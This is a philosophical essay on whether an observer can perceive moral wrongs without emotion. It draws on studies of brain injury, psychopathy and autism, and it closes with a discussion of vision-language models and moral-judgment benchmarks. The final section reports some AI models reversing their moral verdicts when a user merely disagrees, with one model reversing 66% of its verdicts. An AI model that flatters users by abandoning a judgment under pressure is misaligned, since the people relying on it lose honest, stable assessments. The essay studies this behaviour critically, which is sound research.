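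Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are a better comparison. This region, low in the front of the brain, helps feelings influence decisions, and people who injure it often start to make reckless or inconsiderate choices. Unlike people injured in early childhood, these adults had ordinary emotions while they were learning about right and wrong, so they are more like Fred with weakened emotions than Barney is.

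According to May, some evidence suggests that these patients' moral judgment stays relatively intact and that their main problem is motivation. They are more willing than other people to approve of killing one person to save several. But Avramova and Inbar note that the difference appears only when harming someone would serve the general good. These patients give the same answer as everyone else when asked whether a man may hire someone to rape his wife so that he can comfort her afterwards.

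This is the strongest evidence that people can go on condemning wrongs when their emotions have faded, but none of these patients is a real David. The injury blunts emotion without abolishing it, and it may also affect other abilities, such as understanding how an act looks to someone else. People can also know that the husband is acting wrongly without perceiving it. These patients learned long before their injuries that rape is wrong, and they can apply what they learned.

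People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own feelings, but they may still have them. Someone with the condition who calmly condemns an act could easily be Ben, so such cases don't settle whether people can perceive a wrong without feeling anything. If anything, alexithymia is a reason not to rely on what people say they feel, and this applies equally to Mr Jaded. Measuring bodily reactions in people with alexithymia could show whether hidden emotions accompany accurate moral judgment, but it could not by itself show that accurate judgment needs no emotion.

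### May's argument

May draws on much of this evidence to argue that mature moral judgment does not require emotion. May notes that we condemn someone who deliberately poisons a colleague's coffee much more than someone who mistook the poison for sugar, and that we tend to think it worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. People apply distinctions like these quickly, often without being able to state them, even in cases that arouse little feeling, such as damage to property. May thinks unconscious reasoning best explains this. Hume thought that we can mistake a calm passion for reason, but May replies that the reverse mistake is just as possible when reasoning is quick.

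Anyone who thinks that feelings are essential must show that they contribute something this reasoning does not. May finds no good evidence that they do. Making people feel disgust barely changes their moral judgments, and adults with blunted emotions still make such judgments. People with psychopathy have some difficulty with moral concepts, but they also tend to be impulsive, easily distracted and poor at recognising fear and sadness in other people's faces, which could explain the difficulty. Because psychopathy develops early in life, it shows at most that people need emotion to *become* competent moral judges, and May accepts that normal moral development might require it.

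This argument is strong against the view that bare feelings drive moral judgment, but weaker against Hutton. May tries to separate the feeling in an emotion from the thoughts that come with it, and argues that the feeling adds little. But for Hutton, Fred's horror is a single state that represents slavery as wrong. Someone who holds that view wouldn't expect a bad smell to influence moral judgment the way horror at an injustice does.

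May's support for the non-emotional side also creates a problem for it. If quick moral verdicts come from unconscious reasoning, then Mr Jaded infers the wrong, which is Hutton's second explanation, and the presentation version could still be true.

Much depends on how broadly we use the word "reasoning". May does not apply it to everything the mind does automatically. When you still see a door as rectangular while it swings open, your visual system relies on information about angles that you never believe, so May does not call the process reasoning. May leaves open whether we believe the principles that our moral verdicts follow or are just disposed to follow them, as we can follow a rule of logic without believing anything about it. Either way, reaching a moral verdict counts as reasoning because it starts from beliefs about what someone did and meant to do.

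Mr Jaded may first believe that Sam shrugged and smirked, and then quickly conclude that Sam was being rude. Or, as Werner's account of trained perception would suggest, the shrug may look rude to him before he has formed any belief about it. We can't tell which is right from the experiments described so far, because none of them was designed to test this.

### The missing study

Nearly all these experiments used written cases. Every study in the main analysis by Marshall and colleagues relied on hypothetical scenarios, many of them extremely unlikely to arise in everyday life. A written case also states much of what an observer would otherwise have to notice. If you read that a man lied to his sister, you do not have to detect the lie, and you can judge it wrong by applying a rule you learned at school. Performance on such a task, good or poor, therefore cannot show whether someone can perceive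 wrongs without emotion.

*Aberrant neural processing of moral violations in criminal psychopaths* compared 16 psychopathic offenders with 16 other offenders as they judged the severity of violations shown in pictures. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed less between moral and other pictures in the psychopathic group. Harenski, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, gave a similar task to 157 women in prison and 46 who were not. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2021), in *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*, found that psychopathy scores were related to activity in an area associated with abstract reasoning when inmates viewed harmful interactions. That would fit the idea that people with psychopathy have to work out what others see, but the same area is active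 in many tasks. Also, anyone who recognises an assault in a picture can judge it wrong by applying the rule against assault.

A better study would recruit real Mr Jadeds, such as experienced teachers or playground supervisors who have ordinary emotional histories but no longer react much at work. They would watch short films of people interacting, some of which show someone being wronged. No familiar rule should pick out these wrongs. For example, a class might laugh slightly too long at a boy's answer. The researchers would match the films for shouting, tears and anything else that grabs attention. After each film, participants would say quickly whether anything was wrong, and then describe what had happened. Their descriptions would help show whether those who reported nothing wrong had noticed the laughter but missed the wrong, or had not noticed the laughter at all.

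The researchers would also record participants' facial muscles, sweating and brain activity. They would first have to check that the equipment registered mild annoyance in the same people, because a flat recording means little if the equipment can't detect faint emotions. Each participant would watch some films after taking a drug that dampens emotion and others after taking a placebo. If participants rely on a hidden emotion to detect wrongs, they should miss more wrongs on the drug but describe the events equally well. If they detect wrongs equally well on the drug, and on films where their reactions barely register, then they probably don't rely on emotion to do so.

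Even if participants did well on the drug, they might be inferring unfairness rather than seeing it. To test this, the researchers could teach participants to spot a new kind of unfairness in an unfamiliar game, and later tell them that the players in the training films had agreed to every move. If participants had been reasoning by analogy with those films, similar moves should no longer seem unfair to them. If they had learned to *see* the unfairness, the impression might persist even after they stopped believing it, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. This part of the study would be less conclusive, because Väyrynen is right that habits of thought can be stubborn too.

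If experienced teachers passed both tests, a defender of the presentation version could save it only by claiming that the teachers have undetectable emotions that make no difference, or that they infer wrongs from premises they no longer have. If the teachers began to miss wrongs as their reactions weakened, Hutton would probably be right about Mr Jaded, and we would have good reason to suspect that people who describe themselves as Clara does are overlooking an emotion.

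## Whether an observer without emotion could learn or appreciate value

Teachers who could spot a wrong while feeling nothing would refute the presentation version of the emotion-only claim, but not the versions about learning and appreciating value. These teachers had ordinary feelings as children, when they learned what unfairness is, and perhaps they could not have learned it without those feelings. They might also fail to appreciate something about the wrongs they reliably spot.

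### Learning what counts as rude

Linda Zagzebski's theory of emotion suggests why people might need emotion to acquire a concept like rudeness. Zagzebski thinks that when you pity someone, you see him as pitiful, and that the thought and the feeling in seeing him this way are inseparable. The same is true, on her theory, of the most basic moral judgments, such as "that is rude". People later learn to make these judgments with less feeling. Zagzebski calls this "thinning" and thinks we need it to reason and talk about morality. On this view, Mr Jaded can make thin judgments about his pupils only because he once made moral judgments with the feeling included.

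Feelings could help a child learn the concept of rudeness. Interrupting someone, arriving late and using a first name too soon don't look alike, but taking offence at all three would show the child that they belong together. A child who never took offence could instead learn this by watching when other people did. The concept would then depend on other people's emotions but not on the learner's, so this child would be a counterexample to the acquisition version.

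Glen Pettigrove and Koji Tanaka question the link between moral judgment and anger. They point to patience, which Buddhist, Christian and Jewish writers have praised as a virtue. Patient people do not get angry at certain wrongs but can still judge them wrong. Most of them have presumably been angry in the past, so their example doesn't refute the view that people need emotion to learn moral judgment. But it suggests that a person can keep the judgment after giving up the anger.

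How someone learned a skill does not settle how they use it now. *The Authority of Affect* (Johnston 2001) describes a chess master who can see at a glance that a position is a forced stalemate in three moves. He probably learned to do this by working through the moves one at a time, but he no longer does so. Moral perception might likewise stop relying on emotion. May suggests why we would need emotion only at the start. Young children cannot attend to everything and cannot yet reason well, so they rely on quick emotional reactions to direct them to what matters.

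Johnston also raises a possibility that none of the three versions covers, that perception fades gradually after a person stops caring. A chess master who lost interest in the game might keep his ability for a while, but Johnston expects him to see less and less, because his interest was directing his attention. If moral perception works like this, Mr Jaded should be getting worse at noticing rudeness. Johnston gives no evidence of such a decline, and a teacher who has to keep order has a reason to keep looking for rudeness whether or not he cares about it.

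### Injuries early and late in life

If people need emotion mainly for learning, losing it in childhood should do more harm than losing it later. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex blunts emotion, so comparing patients injured at different ages can roughly test this. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 50 short scenarios to people who had this damage by the age of 16. Patients injured as adults answered much like healthy people, but those injured by 16 were more willing to break rules or hurt others for their own benefit. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Patients injured before the age of five gave the most answers of this kind.

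The acquisition version predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not show that the early-injured patients failed to recognise wrongs. The researchers asked "Would you…?", and people can be willing to do things they know are wrong. The patients also gave ordinary answers about whether to lie to save others from physical harm. The researchers concluded that the patients appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests.

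Two cases of brain damage in infancy are more worrying. A girl was run over at fifteen months, and a boy had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes, and their siblings developed normally. As adults, they lied, stole and showed no remorse. When researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. By contrast, people injured as adults can usually still state the moral rules they learned.

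But these two patients also did badly on a puzzle that requires planning and has nothing to do with morality. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain may need this region to be intact to develop normally. Late injuries also affect more than emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, adult patients tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by their outcomes and neglect the person's intentions. So we can't tell how much of either group's difficulty comes from a lack of feeling.

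### Children who feel less guilt

Children with callous-unemotional traits show little guilt or empathy, usually without any brain injury. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions* (Vasconcelos, Viding et al., 2021) cites earlier findings that such children struggle to tell moral rules from conventions. They may say, for example, that if a teacher allows it, hitting someone is as acceptable as leaving the classroom.

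Vasconcelos and colleagues showed cartoons to 47 ordinary boys aged 15 to 18. In one, a boy runs for a train and knocks someone to the ground. Boys with more callous-unemotional traits expected to feel less guilt, and they also rated the acts as less wrong, which the researchers had not predicted. The difference was small. The traits explained about 5% of the variation in wrongness ratings, which averaged 16 out of 20. Among boys with more of these traits, the ratings also depended less on how much guilt they expected to feel. Perhaps these boys relied on something else, such as rules they had learned. They took slightly longer to rate wrongness, which would fit that explanation, but they were also slower to say how guilty they would feel.

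Fragkaki, Cima and Meesters (2016), in *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender*, gave 277 adolescents short stories about boys who did things like kicking a dog or stealing a CD. Those with more callous-unemotional traits reported unusual emotions when they imagined doing these things themselves, but they could say how the boy in the story would feel. So a young person who feels little guilt can still learn when other people feel it, and could in principle use that knowledge to learn which acts are wrong. Fragkaki and colleagues did not ask whether the acts were wrong, so we don't know if these adolescents had learned this.

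Upbringing complicates all of these comparisons. *Morality in middle childhood* notes that some children may become emotionally detached to cope with a harsh environment. Such a child may also have had poor moral teaching, so either the detachment or the teaching could explain a mistaken judgment.

Writers often contrast these children with autistic people, who may find it hard to work out what others are thinking but do not typically lack compassion. May reports that many autistic children can tell moral rules from conventions, and *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes autistic people's moral judgments as similar to those of other people. When judging accidents, however, autistic people tend to give more weight to the outcome and less to what the person intended than other people do, according to a review cited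 in *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism*.

*Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* reports that autistic participants punished accidental harm more when the harm was described more emotionally. If anything, their feelings affected their judgments in a case where other people usually set such feelings aside, so autism should not be treated as a case of moral learning without emotion. Autism suggests that a moral observer also needs to understand intentions, and feeling sorry for the victim does not provide that understanding.

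None of these studies followed a child who felt no emotion and was taught in a way designed for such a child. Ordinary moral education relies heavily on feeling, as when a parent asks, "How would you like it if she did that to you?" Children who feel little may learn less from this, but they might still be able to learn in another way. Deaf children do not pick up speech by listening to their parents, but they can learn a sign language. The evidence makes it plausible that people normally learn about wrongness partly through emotion. The acquisition version is the much stronger claim that nobody could learn about it without emotion.

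### Johnston on what affect reveals

Even a child who learned in another way might miss part of what other people see. Johnston writes, "Absence of appropriate affect makes us aspect-blind." Johnston uses "affect" to mean being struck by the appeal or repulsiveness of things, which usually comes before any full emotion.

Johnston thinks affect does for desire what hearing does for belief. His argument begins by supposing that you suddenly have detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room, but you see and hear nothing. You would wonder why you believed these things. If you heard the people through the wall, you wouldn't wonder, because hearing them would reveal what they were doing.

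The parallel case is an urge, adapted from Warren Quinn, to turn doorknobs counterclockwise. You do not want to open any doors, and you don't enjoy the feel of the knobs. The urge might be strong enough to make you act, but your behaviour would make no sense to you. Johnston considers three explanations of what is missing that do not mention any disclosure of value:

- You may not judge that turning knobs is worthwhile. But Johnston imagines forcing down an unappetising protein bar in order to gain weight. You judge that eating it is good in some way, and you can still wonder why on earth you are doing it.
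- The urge may involve no pleasure or pain. But adding discomfort would only make it like a compulsion to wash your hands, which is still baffling to the person who has it.
- You may not identify with the urge. But someone who is ruining his life with online chess can wish he had no desire to play and still understand it perfectly well, because he sees the appeal of chess.

Johnston concludes that the missing element is a sense of the *appeal* of turning doorknobs. When affect makes a desire intelligible, it does so by revealing something good about what we want.

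Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that rival theories might explain these cases equally well. According to one of them, we project our feelings onto a world that contains no values. Wedgwood adds that affect might reveal value even if we do not literally sense value through it. McCormack (2023) discusses another alternative, Alex Gregory's view that a desire to do something just is a belief that you have a reason to do it. This view would also explain why acting on a desire makes sense.

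Against views like Gregory's, Johnston could point to a lecturer who is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time. She still believes that the course is good for her students, but her words now sound hollow to her, and she keeps going only out of duty. Johnston says that the lecture has lost its immediate intelligibility for her. That seems too strong. The lecturer has lost her sense of the lecture's appeal, but unlike someone who can't stop turning doorknobs, she could easily explain why she is giving it.

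Johnston's argument mainly concerns what is beautiful, charming, banal or repellent, not what is wrong, though one example comes close to wrongness. Many practised target-shooters wince and miss the first time they aim at an animal. Johnston thinks their revulsion reveals something about injuring a body, and that part of becoming a hunter is learning not to attend to it. Johnston also compares people who do the right thing without feeling for it to an archer with no fingers who wins a gold medal. We admire the archer but wouldn't recommend the method. The comparison supports the appreciation version, since it allows that an unfeeling person can get things right.

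### Sorting colours with an instrument

Pelser's comparison with colour-blind people is easier to test if the colour-blind person doesn't have to ask others. Greta, a hypothetical person who sees only shades of grey, carries a meter that beeps when it detects red. With practice, she can sort tomatoes as quickly and accurately as anyone else, but she doesn't know what red looks like. Defenders of the appreciation version think an unemotional observer of wrongs is in Greta's position.

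Denham describes a similar case in which someone, after a brain injury, can no longer see a painting as a bowl of fruit. He identifies its subject by looking up the positions of its lines in an enormous rule book. He gets the right answer but sees only lines and colours.

McGrath presents Maria von Herbert, who wrote to Kant about her despair, as a moral counterpart to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. McGrath imagines that Maria knows everything that morality requires and why. But nothing matters to Maria, who writes, "I feel that a vast emptiness extends inside me." McGrath thinks that Maria, like Mary, lacks a privileged way of experiencing what she knows about.

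The comparison seems right in one respect. Classifying things correctly is different from knowing what it is like to experience them, and a calm observer doesn't know what it is like to be horrified *by this act*. An observer who learned about wrongness only by watching other people's reactions would also depend on others, as Greta depended on somebody who could see red to set the meter.

But we can explain wrongness to a calm observer in a way that we can't explain red to Greta. If Greta asks why a tomato is red, we can tell her about pigments and wavelengths, but that won't show her what the colour is like. If someone asks why it is wrong to burn a cat, we can say that the cat is in agony and that the hoodlums are doing it for fun. These facts make the act wrong, whereas the beep only accompanies red. A calm observer can understand these facts, use them to explain her verdict, notice when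 an excuse undermines it, and apply the same reasons to an act she has never come across before. She may understand the act's wrongness better than a horrified bystander who can't say what is wrong with it.

Denham would question how far such explanations can go. On Denham's account of Murdoch, moral properties are patterns that we cannot fully explain in terms of the facts they depend on, just as a list of notes leaves out the melody. If so, an observer could know every fact about the burning and still miss how the facts fit together. However, people learn to recognise faces and chairs without being able to explain how, and without needing emotion.

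The comparison with colour works better for some of the facts that *make* acts wrong. Someone who had never felt pain could know that the cat was in pain and still not grasp why that was so bad. Explaining it to them would be difficult in the same way as explaining red to Greta. But Clara has burned her hand before, so she knows something about what the cat is going through even if she feels no emotion as she watches. Appreciating why cruelty is wrong may require having suffered at some time, but that is different from having to feel an emotion about each cruel act. It is less clear that someone would need to have suffered to appreciate what is unfair about a rigged raffle.

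### Must seeing a wrong move you?

Maria knows what she ought to do, but nothing attracts her to doing it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. As Denham explains, externalists hold that moral knowledge and motivation are separate. Hume thought that beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, so if your belief that an act is wrong leads you to stop it, you must also have some desire, such as a wish to help the cat or to do the right thing. Internalists hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral claim and remain indifferent to it.

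Murdoch was an internalist. On her view, someone who sees a wrong clearly will feel drawn to act, although other desires may be stronger. Denham argues that psychopathy supports this view, and begins with Dan, a successful media figure who remembered feeling nothing at his best friend's funeral while everyone else cried. An externalist could say that Dan understands other people's suffering but does not care about it. Denham doubts that anyone could really understand suffering and not be moved by it at all. May thinks that people can make moral judgments without being motivated to act on them, as adults with ventromedial damage seem to do. May adds that even philosophers who expect moral judgments to motivate can accept exceptions when a person is not fully rational.

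Johnston takes a position in between. If you learn that something is bad through your revulsion at it, you are motivated to avoid it, because the revulsion is the motivation. But a belief that sums up many past experiences may no longer move you. Zagzebski's account of thinning is similar, in that only the original, felt judgment is bound to motivate.

Depression seems to count against the stricter forms of internalism. Suppose a woman hears her neighbour beating his dog. Last month she would have been furious and gone round at once, but now she is too depressed to care and stays in bed. It is hard to believe that she no longer understands what is wrong with beating a dog, especially if she later feels ashamed that she knew and did nothing.

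If internalism is nevertheless true, it counts against observers who are not moved at all, possibly including David. It does not automatically count against Clara, because someone can be motivated without feeling an emotion. She might calmly call the police and fetch a bucket of water. Johnston might expect this to feel hollow to her, like the lecture on sport. But Clara could point to the cat to explain why she was running with a bucket, while someone with an urge to turn doorknobs has nothing like that to point to.

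## Whether AI perception could meet the conditions

Vision-language models may resemble David, the imaginary person who registers that burning the cat is wrong and feels nothing about it. These AI models take images and text as input and produce text. If you give one a photograph of a man locking a dog in a car on a hot day and ask whether this is morally wrong, it will probably answer that it is. Whether it has perceived a wrong depends on how it reached that answer and on which theory of moral perception is true.

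### What the models get right

In *MORALISE*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 2,481 pairs of real photographs and captions. The pairs cover 13 moral topics, such as honesty, harm and fairness. In some pairs the caption conveys what is wrong, and in others only the photograph does. The models judged whether something was wrong, and on average the three OpenAI models agreed with the human annotators in 88% of cases and the 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 84%. None of the 19 is newer than spring 2025.

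The models did worse when only the photograph showed the violation. They also had trouble identifying *what* was wrong. Mr Jaded can do this by pointing to the shrug, even though he cannot state his principles about rudeness. When Lin and colleagues asked which moral norm someone had violated, the OpenAI models gave an acceptable answer 67% of the time and the open-weight models 43%. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, correctly judged whether something was wrong in 86% of cases but named an acceptable norm in only 12%. Another, LLaVA 7B, scored 97% on violations of justice and 20% or less on every other topic, so it was probably answering "justice" to nearly everything.

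### Verdicts that change when the facts do not

If a model has recognised a wrong, its verdict should stay the same under changes that have no bearing on the act. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (January 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with such changes, such as pasting a green tick onto the photograph or having a user keep insisting that the model was mistaken. On average, the verdict flipped 40% of the time. Changes to the text had much more effect than changes to the picture.

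*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon et al., 2026) looked more closely at disagreement. The researchers gave 13 models photographs without captions, asked for a verdict, and then disputed it without offering new evidence. InternVL3.5-38B reversed 66% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4% and GPT-4o 3%. The GPT-4o figure is misleadingly low because the researchers excluded every case in which either answer was undecided, and the model's undecided answers rose from 22% to 45% after the disagreement.

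A model that reverses its verdict under pressure might be like a witness who changes her statement although her memory of the event is the same. Some of the results fit this comparison. When Rabby and colleagues deleted the conversation, showed InternVL3.5-38B the picture five more times and took the majority answer, reversals fell from 66% to 7%. Without the pressure, the model usually reached the same verdict as before. They also instructed models to reason step by step from visual evidence, but this worked less consistently. On AI-generated pictures from an older benchmark, Yan, Zhang and colleagues' *M³oralBench* (2024), the instruction raised one model's reversals from 7% to 15%.

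The comparison with a witness does not explain how models respond when researchers replace a written dilemma with a picture. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same dilemmas as text and as video-game-style scenes with the text of the dilemma inside the picture. With text alone, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one life and lose ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and lose one. With the picture, it chose to act 30% to 35% of the time whatever the numbers. When models first described the picture in words and then decided from that description, most responded to the numbers much as they had with text. They could extract the numbers from the picture, but the numbers had little effect on decisions made directly from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the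 larger of two Qwen models were more consistent.

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether models make any use of what a picture shows. They paired 8,444 AI-generated pictures with about 22,000 written actions, several to a picture, and people rated how acceptable each action was in that setting. For instance, accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but people rated it neutral when the picture showed someone visibly overheated and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight.

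Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored highly on an overall measure of ranking but did much worse at comparing two actions in the same setting. Where people clearly preferred one action, the models agreed with them in only 53% to 62% of cases, and guessing would have given 50%. A single human rater agreed with the other raters 72% of the time. When Park and colleagues replaced the picture with a grey patch, the models often gave the same rating as before, even where their written reasoning had seemed to depend on the picture. This is good evidence that the models neglect pictures, but less direct evidence about whether they can see a wrong, because the action was always described in the text.

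Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, is the newest model in any of these image studies, and later models may well do better. Written cases provide some evidence of this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the choice and order of the answer words still shifted the moral verdicts of a later model, Claude Opus 5, but much less when the model reasoned at length first.

### From pixels to a moral label

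None of these scores shows how a model gets from a picture to a verdict. The process is easiest to follow in MoralCLIP, which Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, describe in detail. They started from CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into points in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a dog". They then added moral information in four steps:

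1. They took a collection of 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated for moral content.
2. They trained a classifier on these ratings. It cuts a photograph into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines the lists over many layers. For each of five moral themes (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), it outputs the probability that the picture shows a virtue, a vice or neither.
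3. They used the classifier to label about 12,600 further photographs that nobody had rated, and a captioning model to describe all the pictures.
4. They retrained CLIP on the resulting 15,000 pictures and captions, so that those with similar moral labels moved closer together.

In the last step, MoralCLIP's training adds a penalty to CLIP's usual training, which rewards the model for placing a picture near its own caption. The penalty applies when a picture's closeness to another picture's caption doesn't match the overlap between their moral labels. The overlap is 2 × (shared labels ÷ all distinct labels across both) − 1, so it runs from −1 for no shared labels to 1 for identical ones. For example, if a picture of a nurse bandaging a child has the label "care", and a caption about volunteers sharing out food has the labels "care" and "fairness", they share one label out of two, so the target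 is 0. In the best version, the penalty had a weight of 0.4 and the usual training had a weight of 0.6.

Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, CLIP retrieved other black-and-white photographs, while the retrained model, MoralCLIP, retrieved scenes such as two people talking and people working together. On a standard measure of how well a system retrieves pictures that share a moral label, retraining raised the score from 42% to 72%.

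This could all be label-matching, because the training rewards only agreement with the labels, and any visible feature that tends to accompany a label can produce that agreement. Condez and colleagues suggest that even ordinary CLIP groups a few pictures by moral theme by accident, because weapons are associated with harm and animals with care. A system that had learned only to flag weapons could score quite well without responding to anything that makes an attack wrong.

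The labels are not very dependable either. The researchers asked new people to label 200 of the pictures and compared the majority's answers with the classifier's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.45 on care, 0.23 on fairness and 0.02 on authority. The people hardly agreed with one another about fairness, scoring 0.18. Condez and colleagues conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns, which is hard to accept for authority, where its agreement with the majority was close to chance.

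However, the forester also learned to recognise pines by matching a teacher's labels, and how someone learned a skill does not settle what they respond to now. In some ways MoralCLIP is a better model of perceptual learning than of anything else. It processes a picture in a single pass, with no separate stage at which it applies a stated principle to a description of the scene. The moral training also changed how the system processes pictures, because the researchers retrained every layer. For the classifier, they retrained only the last layer of the image encoder and then added the parts that output labels, which is more like learning to make a new judgment about what you already see.

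Conversational models such as LLaVA are closer to Väyrynen's account of moral "seeing" as habitual inference. An image encoder passes its output to a language model, which combines it with the question and writes an answer, sometimes after several sentences of reasoning. If Park and colleagues are right, much of that reasoning starts from the text rather than the picture.

### Theories that require experience

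Audi requires a conscious sense of the moral property, and we can't currently tell whether any AI system has one. Philosophers and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A model's own report is weak evidence because the model learned to talk about experience from human writing. The benchmark scores don't help either, since a system can be accurate without experiencing anything. We therefore have no good evidence that a vision-language model meets Audi's condition, though we can't rule it out.

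The view that perception has moral content faces the same obstacle, because it concerns what perceptual *experience* represents. Siegel's method compares two experiences, so we can't use it if we don't know whether the system has any. But researchers can compare what two versions of a system represent, and they can do this more cleanly than with people because they can train two copies of a model identically except for their moral training. Werner avoided making this comparison with people.

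Condez and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained one version of CLIP on the morally charged pictures and captions alone, and another on the same material with the labels added. The version without labels scored 42% on the retrieval measure, about the same as ordinary CLIP, and the version with labels scored 72%. Extra pictures can't explain the difference, since both versions had the same ones. But the labels may only have taught the second version to give more weight to weapons or smiles. Its representations of virtue and vice also still overlapped a great deal, scoring 0.11 on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (fully separate).

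A vision system can learn to represent something that correlates with moral labels. If the system also has experiences, that might amount to moral content, but we don't know whether it has them.

### Theories that require attention or reliability

Attentional moral perception is easier to test, because it concerns what a perceiver notices and how this affects its verdicts. Vision-language models are transformers, a type of network in which a mechanism called attention controls how much each part of the input affects the processing of the rest. This mechanism operates on all input, including punctuation and patches of sky, so its name is little evidence that the models have moral attention. The University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025) describes Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu's view that transformers nonetheless play a role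 similar to practical judgment, because their sensitivity to context can bring in morally salient facts. Sanwoolu denies that this makes AI systems moral agents.

The models tested so far meet the attentional condition only in part. They often answer correctly when the wrongdoing is shown only in a photograph, so they must be picking up something relevant to it. But according to the theory, what a perceiver attends to also influences its moral judgments. LLaMA-3.2-90B could extract the number of lives at stake from a picture and still choose as if the number made no difference. This differs from John's failure on the subway, because he had not really noticed the woman's discomfort. Better attention would not obviously help a model that reports a relevant feature correctly and then ignores it.

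McGrath's and Lyons's theories might seem the easiest for a machine to satisfy, because they require a trained and reliable system, not a moral experience. Current models are fairly reliable about clear violations when nobody argues with them, but they are unreliable when they must compare two actions in the same setting, and many open-weight models are unreliable as soon as a user disagrees. Human perception is also reliable only under certain conditions, such as good light, but those conditions usually affect what reaches the senses, whereas a user's disagreement doesn't change the picture the model is given.

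The scores also measure agreement with people, so a model that matches the annotators perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Condez and colleagues point out that averaging many people's ratings into one label erases differences between cultures, so a model trained on such labels learns a compromise that some of the raters would reject.

Another obstacle is that both theories explain when a *belief* about a moral matter counts as knowledge or perception, so a system without beliefs can't satisfy them. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, both on theories that attribute beliefs based on patterns of behaviour and on theories that require internal representations. Semler was writing in January 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Still, the frequent reversals give the behavioural version of the argument some support. If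 a model condemns an act, approves of it when a user objects, and condemns it again in a new conversation, it is hard to say what it believes about the act. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely reversed themselves, so this argument is much weaker for them.

The open-weight models that give way easily do not meet the reliability condition. For the steadier ones, the answer depends partly on whether they have beliefs, which philosophers have not settled.

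### Could a machine understand wrongness without consciousness?

If no current model is conscious, it might still be possible to build an unconscious machine that knows and understands what is wrong with burning a cat. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler argues that such a machine could even be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

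Semler goes through the abilities that moral agency seems to require and argues that none of them needs consciousness. One is sensitivity to morally relevant features. You can learn that someone is in pain by hearing him scream, by being told, or by inferring it from what you know about the brain. Semler thinks you need this information, but it doesn't matter how you get it. Another ability is moral understanding. On Alison Hills's account, which Semler adopts, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. These are all reasoning abilities, and none obviously requires feeling.

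This argument supports moral perception less than it supports moral agency, because theories of perception are about how a perceiver gets its information. Semler's machine might know about wrongs only in the way that someone in McGrath's example knows the colour of a shirt from reading a text message. If Semler is right, the machine could have what matters most for acting well, but Audi could still deny that it had perceived anything.

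Other philosophers think that such a machine could not understand wrongness. Semler discusses Raffaele Rodogno, who compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who, like Greta, identifies colours with an instrument. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people do, but she would not grasp why certain colours calm or cheer people, because that depends on what the colours look like. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people and even why, by studying the brain. She could also guess that red suggests anger because it is the colour of blood and fire. This shows that she could *know* about the connection, but Rodogno could answer that she still wouldn't find blue calming, and that there is something about the connection she has not grasped.

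Carissa Véliz holds the more modest view that we need not have felt every kind of pain to understand other people's, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler points out that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine its suffering. That is true, but everyone who understands this has suffered in some way. Semler admits this, accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and calls the claim that one could exist partly speculative. Semler still thinks that those who require some first-hand experience must explain what it would add.

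Experiencing suffering may help you grasp why it is bad, and not just that people try to avoid it. If so, an unconscious machine could not grasp why any kind of suffering is bad, though this would matter less for recognising an unfair distribution of food.

Semler attributes a different objection to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, that nobody could program a robot to make moral judgments because nobody can reduce morality to rules. Semler answers that this is a problem with one way of building machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. MoralCLIP supports this answer because its developers gave it examples, which is also how a forester learns about pines, and never gave it a moral rule.

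### Whose emotions are missing?

Even a machine that perceived wrongs might not be a case of moral perception without emotion. The 2,716 people who rated photographs for MoralCLIP's training data had ordinary emotions, and presumably some of them reacted emotionally to the photographs. A model trained on their ratings is like the child who learns about rudeness from other people's reactions. If the model perceived wrongness without feeling anything, it would refute the acquisition version of the emotion-only claim, but it would not show that a community without emotions could have produced those ratings.

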